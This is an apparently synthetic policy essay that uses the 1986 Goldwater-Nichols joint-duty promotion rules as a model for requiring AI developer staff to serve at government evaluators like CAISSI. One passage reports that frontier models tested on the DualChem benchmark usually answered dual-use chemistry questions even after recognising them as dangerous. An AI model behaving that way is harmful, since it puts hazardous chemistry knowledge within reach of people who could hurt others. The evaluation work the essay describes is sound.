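# Joint-Duty Promotion Rules under the Goldwater-Nichols Act as a Model for Rotating Staff between AI Developers and Government Evaluators

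## The armed services, the AI developers and the government testers

A joint-duty promotion rule bars military officers from the highest ranks until they have served in an organisation that draws on more than one branch of the armed forces. The US Congress included such a rule in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 for officers seeking to become generals or admirals. A similar rule for artificial intelligence would require staff at the companies that build the most capable AI models to work for a period at a government testing body before being promoted to senior posts.

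Under weaker versions of the idea, firms and government would lend each other staff, but individuals could choose whether to take part and their promotion would not depend on it. A third position rejects both mandatory and voluntary rotation, holding that people who test AI models should never work for the firms whose models they test. All three positions depend on beliefs about how certain institutions work, some of them military and some only a few years old.

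### Services, joint organisations and promotion boards

The US Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force are separate services, each with its own budget, schools and ideas about how to win a war. A young officer joins one and normally stays in it until retirement.

Most wars need more than one service, so the United States also has joint organisations, in which officers from several services work together. These include the Joint Staff in the Pentagon, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the combatant commands. Central Command, for instance, directs American soldiers, ships and aircraft in the Middle East, while the services recruit, train and equip those forces. A post in a joint organisation is called a joint duty assignment, or joint billet, if it appears on an official Pentagon list.

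Promotion boards largely decide which officers rise. A board is a panel of senior officers, most of them from the candidates' own service, who read the files of everyone eligible for the next rank and recommend a limited number. The president then nominates generals and admirals and the Senate confirms them, but an officer the board has passed over rarely gets that far. Before 1986, ambitious officers had good reason to stay close to their own service, whose senior officers would judge them for promotion. Congress aimed its joint-duty rule at this promotion decision. The AI industry has no equivalent point of selection, because each company decides for itself whom to promote and how.

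### The developers and their teams

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and the number of others depends on the definition used. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says six frontier developers are involved in the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI).

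Some developers close behind the leading ones are beyond the reach of any American promotion rule. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' skill at cyber attack and defence and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, did about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

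A frontier developer's technical staff fall roughly into two groups. Capability teams make models more able, for example by testing which mix of training data produces a model that can finish longer programming jobs. Safety teams study and reduce the risks a model poses, for example by trying to trick it into explaining how to make a nerve agent, then retraining it to refuse. Their work sometimes overlaps, since teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, but the two groups usually have different managers and measures of success.

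### What government evaluators do

A government evaluator is a public body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release, to find out what harm they could do and how well their safeguards work. The American evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and got its current name in the autumn of 2026. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute.

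A chemistry test of October 2026 gives some idea of the work. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale AI and CAISSI worked together on DualChem, a set of 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same answer could help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one. The government chose the subject and experts wrote the questions, which the partners kept private so that no model could have learned the answers in training. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. They were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. More worryingly, even when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered, and how readily it answered did not match the balance of risk and benefit.

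Much of the expertise this work requires is at the AI developers, which is the practical reason for the interest in rotating staff. The British institute's research agenda is wider still, covering not only cyber misuse and safeguards but also whether models behave as their developers intend, whether people can keep control of a model that does not, whether models can copy themselves or do AI research unaided, and how far they can sway people's opinions.

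The findings can matter a lot to a company. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on new Anthropic models because of their offensive cyber capabilities, and lifted the controls after about two weeks. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said at the time that researchers from the American centre had tested its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It is unclear whether those tests influenced the department, but a developer has good reason to care who the testers are and what they think.

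### Testing by consent

American testing is voluntary. Under Biden, the leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. The Trump administration has kept testing voluntary but made part of it secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", critical infrastructure firms that get them early. The federation objects that the NSA director also sets the standard, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

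The public knows little about how this works in practice. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The split between NIST and the NSA complicates a rotation scheme, because "government service" could mean either a job at a standards agency that traditionally publishes its work or a job requiring a security clearance, which staff could say almost nothing about when they returned to the firm.

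Britain's institute has no power to compel developers either. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion piece broadly friendly to the institute, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The weakness became clear when Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both firms to keep the models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their review. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official described it as standing policy for every new frontier model. British access resumed after 17 days.

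Developers now work with government testers voluntarily, and a promotion rule with legal force would make part of that work compulsory. Neither government can yet require a developer to hand over a model for testing, and requiring it to send its rising managers to a government tester for a year or two would be a larger step.

### The condition of the two institutes

A rotation scheme also needs somewhere to send people, and CAISSI was in a poor state when the Associated Press reported on it on 8 November 2026 (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. A White House office had also recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to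 protect current staff.

Critics of that last change told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, and both views could turn out to be right.

The leadership trouble began in April, when the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director and dropped him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department then told Mitchell that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also act as head of the centre, and in November he was still doing both jobs.

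The centre stopped publishing on the capabilities of leading models at about the same time. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told it to stop. In August, members of Congress began asking why. Scale, not the centre, published DualChem in October.

Congress may enlarge the centre, for which it appropriated up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee voted unanimously in late June for a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift the bill's cap on the number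 of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. Such a cap could limit rotation if visiting staff from the developers counted towards it. Even without a cap, a centre with a $10 million budget could probably host only a handful of visitors before they outnumbered their supervisors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is better resourced. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing power worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October, but this is not an annual figure, so it cannot simply be added to the £66 million.

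The institute has also been through an upheaval. In July the British government scrapped the institute's parent ministry, the technology ministry, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Unlike CAISSI, though, it has two directors who look permanent, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a public letter to the prime minister at the end of November.

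It has also recruited heavily from the developers, though no rule requires their staff to come. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was Jade Leung, who used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its senior scientists included former team leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among its successes, given that its salaries are lower than the private sector's. This differs from rotation, however, because these people changed employers, and nothing obliges them to go back or a developer to keep a place for them.

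### Private evaluators

Some outside testers are private organizations. METR, an American nonprofit, is known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete on its own, and some private evaluators now work inside developers with access close to an employee's. Government testing is also voluntary, so both kinds of tester depend on developers for access. But a METR researcher answers to a private board, while a CAISI employee answers to the Commerce Department, is subject to federal conflict-of-interest law and may handle classified material. Time at METR would count as government service only if the rule were written to include it.

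Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, fall between the AI developers and the government testers. They are not government agencies, but their agreements with the agencies that sponsor them restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to bring in these centres to assess the government's standards for frontier models.

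### Two separations

"Silo" here could mean the divide between the developer and the government evaluator, or a quite different one inside the developer, between its safety team and its capability team.

The armed services resemble a developer's safety and capability teams more than they resemble a developer and its government evaluator. The Army and Navy answer to the same president, are supposed to fight on the same side and do not inspect each other, so an officer who comes to share some of the other service's outlook is doing what Congress hoped for. Safety and capability teams likewise answer to one chief executive, who could order them to swap members without any new law. A developer and a government evaluator have different employers and partly opposed duties. A tester who comes to share the developer's outlook may have learned something useful, or may have succumbed to capture, the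 drift of an overseer towards the interests of those it oversees.

Narrowing the divide between AI developers and the government may not narrow the one between capability and safety teams within a developer, and the reverse is also true. If a capability researcher at OpenAI spends two years at CAISSI and returns to a bigger job on the same capability team, OpenAI and the government may understand each other better, but OpenAI's safety team may notice no change. If Anthropic makes every research manager spend a year on a safety team, the managers may come to plan their training runs differently, but CAISSI will have the same staff, budget and view of Anthropic's models as before.

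## How the 1986 law tied promotion to joint duty

Joint duty was a career risk before 1986 because each service's own officers dominated its promotion boards. A Navy commander on the Joint Staff could miss promotion to captain because he had backed an Army plan over a Navy one, or because he had been away from the fleet while his rivals commanded ships. Even officers who accepted joint posts therefore had reason to defend their own service's interests in them.

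General David Jones made this criticism publicly in 1982, while chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the American military. In October 1985 a Senate staff study led by James Locher reached much the same view. Officers mostly did not want joint duty, had little preparation for it and left soon after learning the job.

Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), later published figures that fit this account. GAO's *Military Personnel* (1988) covers the careers of 68 Air Force pilots, navigators and missile officers whom promotion boards selected for brigadier general in 1986 and 1987. About 78% had worked at Air Force headquarters, but only 15% had worked for the Joint Chiefs or the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and 12% in a multi-service or allied command. Officers who did serve in joint organisations seldom stayed long. Of 46 generals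 and admirals who left a joint organisation shortly before the act passed, 26 had served there for less than two years and only one for three years or more.

The Pentagon already had a regulation requiring officers to serve in a joint assignment before they could become generals. But it let them substitute "joint equivalent" posts inside their own service's department. According to GAO, officers got credit for such posts even when the work had very little to do with other services. Congress therefore had an example of a promotion requirement that had failed because the services could meet it without sending officers outside their own departments.

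### What Congress required

Title IV of the *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* contains the personnel rules. It required the defense secretary to publish a list of joint duty assignments, limited to posts in which an officer gains "significant experience in joint matters". Joint matters meant work on using land, sea and air forces together, such as strategy, war plans and the command of combat operations. Training courses and posts inside the officer's own department did not count.

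In April 1987 the Pentagon asked Congress to relax that last exclusion and count 250 posts inside the services' own departments as joint duty, provided the chairman of the Joint Chiefs certified each one. GAO pointed out that such posts tend to strengthen an officer's loyalty to his own service. It also said the Pentagon's working definition of joint duty was based on what an organisation did, not on what the individual job involved. The Pentagon disputed GAO's reading of its definition.

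Congress also created a category of officer called the joint specialist. The services nominated candidates, and the defense secretary chose among them with the chairman's advice. Candidates had to complete a course at a joint military school, such as those of the National Defense University, and then a full tour in a joint post. Officers with scarce combat skills could qualify after a tour of only two years. Specialists or nominees had to fill about half of all joint posts above the rank of captain (lieutenant in the Navy). The secretary also had to mark at least 1,000 posts as critical, and only specialists could hold those.

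The law also stopped the services from taking officers straight back after joint school. It required every specialist who graduated, and more than half of the other graduates, to go to a joint post next.

A joint tour had to last at least three and a half years for colonels and below, and three years for generals and admirals. The secretary could excuse an individual from the minimum, but the average across all tours still had to meet it. If one colonel left after two years, another had to stay for five to make up the difference.

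The best-known provision barred boards from selecting an officer for brigadier general, or rear admiral (lower half) in the Navy, unless he or she had served in a joint duty assignment. These one-star ranks are the lowest grade of general or admiral. After selection, the officer had to attend a course on working with the other services. A future Army chief of staff needed at least one joint assignment as a general, unless the president waived the requirement. The other service chiefs, the heads of the combatant commands and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also needed joint experience as a general or admiral.

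Congress left the promotion boards in the services' hands but gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs a role in their work. Any board considering officers with joint experience had to include at least one member, chosen by the chairman, who was serving in a joint post, though the defense secretary could exempt the Marine Corps. The chairman then reviewed the board's report to see whether the board had given proper weight to performance in joint posts. If he thought it had not, the head of the service's department could return the report to the board, call a special board or take other action. The defense secretary had to address any remaining disagreement before the list went to the president. The chairman's objections could delay the list, but he had no power to add or remove names.

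### The promotion-rate comparisons

Congress also set targets for how often officers with joint experience should win promotion. Each target compares officers of the same service, in the same grade and competing for the same promotions:

- Promotion rate of officers who are or have been on the Joint Staff ≥ promotion rate of officers who are or have been on their own service's headquarters staff.
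- Promotion rate of joint specialists ≥ promotion rate of officers who are or have been on their own service's headquarters staff.
- Promotion rate of all other officers who are or have been in joint posts ≥ promotion rate of all officers in their service.

Headquarters staff were a demanding standard because the services sent many of their best officers there. Suppose an Army board considers 200 lieutenant colonels who have worked at Army headquarters and promotes 100 of them, a rate of 50%. If 40 of the candidates have served on the Joint Staff, the Army must promote at least 20 of them to meet its target. If it promotes only 14, a rate of 35%, the defense secretary must immediately tell Congress about the failure and what he is doing to prevent another. Even when the services meet their targets, he must report the rates at least every six months.

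Congress told the secretary to ensure that the officers sent to joint posts were good enough to be expected to win promotion at the target rates. The targets were not quotas for promotion boards, which could still pass over a weak candidate from the Joint Staff. A service that fell short was supposed to send better officers next time. The drawback was that a service that kept missing its targets faced no automatic consequence beyond repeated reports to Congress.

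The Pentagon instead wanted a single comparison of all officers in joint posts with all officers in the service. GAO objected that strong officers on the Joint Staff would raise the joint group's average, letting the services fill other joint posts with weaker officers and still meet the target. The Pentagon agreed with that analysis.

Pentagon officials were less happy that the targets counted an officer who had served in a joint post as part of the joint group for the rest of his career. They worried that this looked like permanent favouritism and took attention away from current performance, so they proposed to follow most officers only until their next normal chance of promotion. The auditors replied that, under that proposal, the targets for promotion from colonel to general would cover only officers who had done their joint duty late.

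### Why the law needed a gate and a floor

The joint-duty precondition for one-star rank can block an individual officer's promotion. The promotion-rate targets set a minimum for a whole group, and they also apply at lower ranks. Either rule would have been easy to evade without the other.

Many of the officers in joint posts are majors and lieutenant colonels, most of whom will never come close to becoming generals. If the law had only required joint duty for promotion to general, a service could have sent its few likely generals to joint posts and filled the rest with people it could spare. Its promotion boards could also have gone on punishing joint duty at lower ranks. The requirement would not have protected a major who returned from the Joint Staff and failed to make lieutenant colonel, because that officer would never have been considered for general.

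If the law had only set minimum promotion rates for officers in joint duty, a service could have met them by sending many good officers while keeping at home the few it had already chosen for its top commands. Those rates were group averages, so they did not require any particular officer to go, and Congress most wanted to reach the future service chiefs. The law reached them by requiring joint duty for promotion to general or flag rank, and the minimum tour length made it harder for them to meet that requirement with a short visit.

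### The waivers

Congress allowed for exceptions from the start. Under the current text, the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for consideration for promotion*, the defense secretary may waive the one-star requirement in five situations:

- The waiver is necessary "for the good of the service". The new general's first assignment must then be a joint one.
- The board is selecting the officer mainly for scientific and technical qualifications for which no joint requirements exist.
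- The officer is a chaplain, a military lawyer, or a doctor, dentist, nurse or other medical specialist.
- The officer is already in a joint post when the board selects him or her, has at least two unbroken years of joint service and has finished the required joint schooling.
- The officer served in a joint post that began before 1987, for long enough to count as a full tour under the rules of the time. Hardly anyone still serving could use this one.

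Each waiver covers one named officer. The secretary may delegate the decision only to a deputy, under or assistant secretary, and may not delegate it for the first type of waiver.

The scientific and technical waiver matters most for copying the rule in AI companies. In the armed forces it covers a small minority of officers, and Pentagon regulations must name the categories that qualify. At a frontier developer, a large share of senior staff hold their positions because of their scientific and technical skill. If a rule for developers used the same wording, a company could argue that its head of research, its chief scientist and most of the managers under them were exempt. The military waiver also applies only if the officer's field has no joint requirements, and a similar condition could narrow the exemption for AI developers. Applying it would require deciding which kinds of AI research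 a government evaluator doesn't need to understand, and there are probably few.

When the Navy said it could not spare the officers who run the reactors on its submarines and aircraft carriers, Congress gave it more time rather than an exemption. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress ordered a transition plan in December 1987 and gave the Navy until January 1997 to move as many of these nuclear officers as practicable through joint posts. Until then, a nuclear officer could become a one-star admiral without joint duty but needed it to earn a second star.

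### Four decades of amendments

The 1986 text required only that an officer had "served in" a joint post to qualify for promotion, but by April 1988 the officer had to have completed a full tour.

The services took much longer to produce enough officers who met the joint-duty requirement. In 1993 Congress told each service to plan its assignments so that by January 1999 it would have enough officers with a full joint tour to fill its one-star ranks in an orderly way. Some officers received transitional waivers in the meantime, but they could not rise to three-star rank until they had completed the joint tour they had missed. The services therefore had more than 12 years from the 1986 law to adjust, even though they controlled every officer's postings.

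The main dispute was over how long tours should last. In 1987 the Pentagon asked to cut the minimum to three years for officers up to colonel and two years for generals. Its officials argued that rising officers already had full careers, that long absences eroded their fighting skills, and that tours of three and a half years forced families to move in the middle of a school year.

GAO checked the first two arguments against officers' actual careers and got mixed results. For half of the new Air Force generals, the longest period away from flying and missile units had lasted 3.8 years or more, so a joint tour could fit if it replaced other desk work. The Navy had less room for a joint tour, because the typical new admiral's longest period ashore, not counting shore commands, was 2.8 years. A three-year tour would also have let between 9% and 15% more officers meet the joint-duty requirement.

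The trade-off was sharper for generals. The Air Force used a computer model to simulate vacancies in the most senior posts, which the auditors thought reasonable but did not fully check. With three-year joint tours, at least two fully qualified candidates were available for only 13% of vacancies, and the president would have had to waive the joint requirement for 37%. With two-year tours, at least two were available for 42% of vacancies, and 12% would have required a waiver.

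Required tours have since become much shorter. In May 2016 the legal minimum for colonels and below was three years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Officer Personnel Management*. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported in 2026 that officers must now serve at least 22 months, just over half of the original 42. If a newcomer needs six months to learn the job, an officer who serves the minimum now gives a joint organisation 16 months of experienced work, down from 36.

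Congress also loosened the rules on which posts specialists had to fill. In 1988 it let non-specialist officers hold up to a fifth of the critical posts until 1994, and in 1996 it cut the minimum number of critical posts from 1,000 to 800. The current law, the U.S. Code's *Management policies for joint qualified officers*, sets no fixed number and leaves the secretary to designate an "appropriate" one. In 2014 Congress repealed the requirement for an annual report on how the services were carrying out the joint-officer rules.

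Congress made the largest change in two steps. From October 2007, it replaced the joint specialty with several levels of joint qualification, each with its own education and experience requirements. In October 2008, designation as a joint-qualified officer replaced a completed joint tour as the requirement for one-star rank.

This change made the promotion requirement stricter about education and more flexible about experience. The 1986 act let an officer become a brigadier general without first attending a joint school, but candidates now need that schooling. Below the rank of general, the secretary can waive it only for someone who has completed two full joint tours, and such waivers may not exceed 10% of the officers in a grade who become joint-qualified in a year. Officers can now gain the required experience through a full tour in a listed post or through other assignments that show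 mastery of joint matters, under rules the secretary writes. The Pentagon regained some of the discretion that Congress had taken away in 1986 over what counts as joint.

The Congressional Research Service describes a long-running disagreement over the joint-assignment rules. Some think the rules steer the ablest and most ambitious officers to the right places, while others find them too rigid and want a wider range of posts to count as joint duty.

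### One officer's path to brigadier general

Claire Novak, a hypothetical Army engineer, has just become a major. She has perhaps 14 years before a board considers her for brigadier general, about as long as the Air Force officers in the auditors' sample took. The two ranks in between are lieutenant colonel and colonel.

Novak spends her first years as a major with engineer units, makes lieutenant colonel and commands a battalion. The Army then sends her to the National War College for ten months. At least half of the graduates who are not yet joint-qualified must go to a joint post in one of their next two assignments, and she is one of those sent. She had hoped for a job at Army headquarters, where the generals who will later judge her could see her work. Before 1986 that job would probably have been the wiser choice. Now she goes to Central Command, where she plans how Air Force aircraft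 and Navy ships would move bridges and fuel to an Army division.

After 22 months she has completed both the schooling and the tour, and the Pentagon designates her a joint-qualified officer. She returns to the Army, becomes a colonel and commands a brigade. When the board for brigadier general meets, her designation satisfies the law's joint-duty requirement, but it does not set her apart from most of her serious competitors, who also have it.

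School and joint duty have taken Novak 32 months. Under the original minimum they would have taken 52, and the extra 20 months are nearly as long as an Air Force colonel in the auditors' sample spent commanding a wing. If she had stayed in Army posts throughout, the Army could still have asked the defense secretary for a waiver for the good of the service. With that waiver, her first job as a general would have been a joint one.

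### The Joint Warfighting Evaluation

Novak's designation shows where she has studied and served, but not how well she would run an operation involving several services. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose that officers can treat the existing requirements as a "box checking" exercise.

The Pentagon is now adding a test. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services in a memo of 20 May 2026 to develop a measure of "joint warfighting ability". The memo did not define the term, and it covered sergeants and other non-commissioned officers as well as officers. Eight days later Anthony Tata, the under secretary for personnel, set up a team to design a Joint Warfighting Evaluation for colonels and Navy captains who are candidates for one-star rank. It would assess their operational analysis,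 communication and decision-making.

Tata gave the team 60 days to produce options. He chose Stuart Scheller to lead the committee overseeing the team. Scheller is a former Marine lieutenant colonel who was court-martialled after he publicly criticised the withdrawal from Afghanistan. In a letter of 27 July, published by the Office of Rep. Cisneros (2026), 15 members of the House of Representatives questioned Scheller's appointment. They asked what authority allowed it and whether serving generals would have any say over the criteria. They also wrote that Hegseth had removed or blocked 22 prospective one-star officers in the previous year without explanation. They were worried about a new test partly because they already doubted that promotions were decided on merit.

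*Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the evaluation publicly on 22 September. By then officials were also calling it the Joint Warfighter Evaluation. *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that each service will choose its own format, from written exams to digital wargames. If so, the services will again have considerable control over what counts as joint ability, and a Navy captain's result may be hard to compare with an Army colonel's.

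The Marine Corps said on 1 October that it had begun planning its own version. Lieutenant General Thomas Savage, who runs its training command, called the evaluation "an objective data point" that adds to what the Corps already knows about an officer (Terrill, 2026, *Marine Corps plans new warfighter test for future generals*). That sounds more like one item in a candidate's file than a second requirement for promotion. The evaluation is also based on Pentagon memos, which a later secretary could withdraw, while only Congress can remove the requirement that a new general be joint-qualified.

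## The case for requiring government service before senior posts in AI firms

The first argument for making government service a condition of promotion at AI firms is that the right people might not volunteer for it.

Suppose CAISI invites each developer to lend it a researcher for a year. One firm's best training specialist is about to lead a large run and expects a promotion if it goes well, so she stays. The firm instead sends someone it can spare, perhaps a researcher between projects or one who already cares about public service. That person may be very good, but CAISI is unlikely to get the people who will run the company in ten years. Before 1986, joint military organisations had the same difficulty getting future generals to serve in them.

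A promotion requirement gives the training specialist a reason to want the posting. She will probably ask for it early, before her team depends on her, and her manager will find it harder to refuse because refusing would block her career. CAISI could then choose among strong applicants. Without the requirement, a researcher who volunteers for government work may look like a critic of the firm or someone whose career has stalled. If every future executive had to serve, colleagues would have little reason to assume either.

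Competition between firms is another reason to make service compulsory. In an invented example with three developers, a firm loses 3 points by sending a top researcher to government for a year. Each researcher sent improves government testing, which is worth 2 points to every firm because all of them suffer when a badly designed test delays a release or misses a danger. If all three firms send someone, each gains 6 points and loses 3. A firm that keeps its researcher while the other two send theirs gains 4 and loses nothing. Each firm does better by sending nobody, whatever the others do, but if all three do this, they all end up with zero. A law binding all three would solve any problem of this kind. It would not bind Chinese developers, so American firms could still complain of losing ground.

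The remaining argument is that executives would understand government testing from experience. A head of research deciding whether to give government testers three weeks or three days with a new model would have had to test one in three days herself. She would know which tests a developer can pass without fixing the underlying problem, and which requests for access matter. This benefit would come slowly, because someone who serves at 30 might not run research until 40.

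The arguments about volunteers and competition are the most convincing because they assume only that people and firms act in their own interests. The claim that a year of testing changes how someone later runs a company is less certain. The scheme also depends on staff wanting promotion enough to serve for it, but some could instead quit and join a firm the rule doesn't cover.

### Proposals for the government's own staff

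Two proposals come close to this idea, but both concern people who already work for the government. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, proposed certifying military officers in emerging technology through a process modelled on joint qualification. The proposal would have reserved certain military posts for certified officers.

The other is the Joint AI Career Track, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) put forward in mid-2026. In ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, Jacqueline Viteznik proposes that each armed service create a dedicated AI career track for uniformed and civilian staff, who could move without setting back their careers. That would remove a penalty for moving, whereas the 1986 law made moving a condition of promotion to the top ranks. ARI also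 wants a reserve of industry and university experts with security clearances who could join the government at short notice. The reserve would bring in company staff, but for emergencies rather than as a step towards promotion.

A provision in the House's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 is closer to a real qualification rule. According to ARI, Section 834 would require civilians in critical purchasing roles at the Pentagon to show proficiency in a set of skills that includes AI literacy. The department could not accept completed training or a certificate as sufficient proof. A rule for AI firms would need a similar safeguard. Otherwise, a researcher could spend her year at CAISI working for her old team and still qualify.

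### Staffing provisions in the House bills

Neither of the two broad AI bills Jay Obernolte put forward in 2026 contains a promotion rule for developers. The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require CAISI's director to report to Congress every year on the centre's staffing gaps and recommend ways to fill them, "including through rotations, fellowship programs" and other means of drawing on private expertise. It would not require any firm to lend staff.

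The draft would do more for ordinary hiring. The commerce secretary could appoint scientists and engineers to the centre outside the usual civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The draft would also remove NIST's limit of 15 expert appointments. The Labor Department could hire up to 20 AI experts, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Some of this could pass without the rest, since the text on CAISI comes from an older bipartisan bill, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper.

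The draft act would also limit what visitors from developers could do. It defines a "temporary fellow" as anyone who works for an agency but is not a federal employee. Before a fellow did AI work for an agency under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would have to certify that the fellow would perform no inherently governmental function. Federal law uses that term for work so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees should do it. Inspectors general would check each year who was paying the fellows and what they did.

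A researcher on loan to CAISI but still on OpenAI's payroll would therefore count as a temporary fellow. She could probably run tests and advise on the results, but she could not license an auditor or refer a developer to the attorney general, two powers the draft would give the centre. If the posting is meant to show future executives how the government makes such decisions, they would learn more as temporary federal employees.

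The draft's section on CAISI would also expire three years after enactment. The armed services needed more than 12 years to adjust to the joint-duty rule, so a promotion rule for AI firms could hardly depend on an institution whose legal basis would last only three.

The second bill is the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July and lists three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does not require staff exchange or government service. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license private auditors to assess the largest developers. Those auditors would have to show that they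 are independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if they ceased to be. Developers' staff could not easily fulfil a service requirement at these firms, so most placements would have to be in government.

The Senate may yet produce something different. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on its Commerce Committee, released principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A bigger testing programme would at least have more room for visiting staff.

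### Writing the rule into law

Congress could directly regulate promotion to general because military ranks are the government's own. AI firms choose their own job titles and can change them at any time. If a law required government service before promotion to "vice president of research", a firm could avoid the requirement by calling the same job "research lead".

Aviation law requires American airlines to fill certain management posts "or equivalent positions", so changing a title achieves little. Federal Aviation Administration rules require the director of operations at a large airline to hold the highest grade of pilot's certificate and have three years of recent experience managing comparable flights. A director of safety needs suitable training and experience, but no set number of years. The agency can allow exceptions, and an airline that ignores the requirements risks losing its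 permission to fly.

Since 2016, British banks have needed their regulators' approval before someone takes on a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The regulators judge whether the person is fit for the job, including competence, but don't require any particular earlier post. They define the functions by responsibility, with a catch-all category for anyone who has overall charge of part of the business and holds no other listed function. A bank that renames its head of trading a "senior adviser" therefore still needs approval if that person runs trading. The regulators can fine the bank and ban the individual.

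Neither precedent requires service with the government. A pilot can gain management experience at any of several airlines, but only the government could offer places at CAISI. An administration on bad terms with one developer could therefore turn its candidates away and leave it unable to fill its top posts. A fair law would have to guarantee each firm a number of places, or waive the requirement for anyone the centre refused.

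A workable rule for AI developers would probably define the posts by the decisions their holders make. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish how they decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. A service requirement could cover everyone who can approve either step, and everyone who can authorise a training run above the bill's threshold for a frontier model, which is 10^26 computing operations. It would have to apply to everyone who holds such a post, not only people promoted into it, because a firm could otherwise fill the post with a rival's executive who had never served in government. Founders would need an exemption or a long transition, since nobody promoted them into their posts.

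The bill also offers a possible way to enforce such a rule. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement with the under secretary every year, and Congress could require the statement to list the people in covered posts and the dates of their government service. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could sue a firm that broke the rule.

The size of the fine would matter a great deal. The bill's penalty for failing to file a proper statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a large developer might pay to keep an indispensable head of research. Its penalty for most other breaches is up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, and few firms would pay that for one person.

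Firms could still find some ways around even a careful definition. A firm could give formal approval power to an executive who had served at CAISI but signed whatever an unqualified chief scientist decided. It could also spread the decision across a committee, or leave the post empty and appoint one "acting" head after another. Auditors under both bills would assess whether the senior staff responsible for a developer's safety rules have real power, and they could look for figureheads in the same way. Employees usually know who makes the decisions, and the Great American AI Act draft would protect those who report breaches of federal AI law. According to Trahan's office, an employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay.

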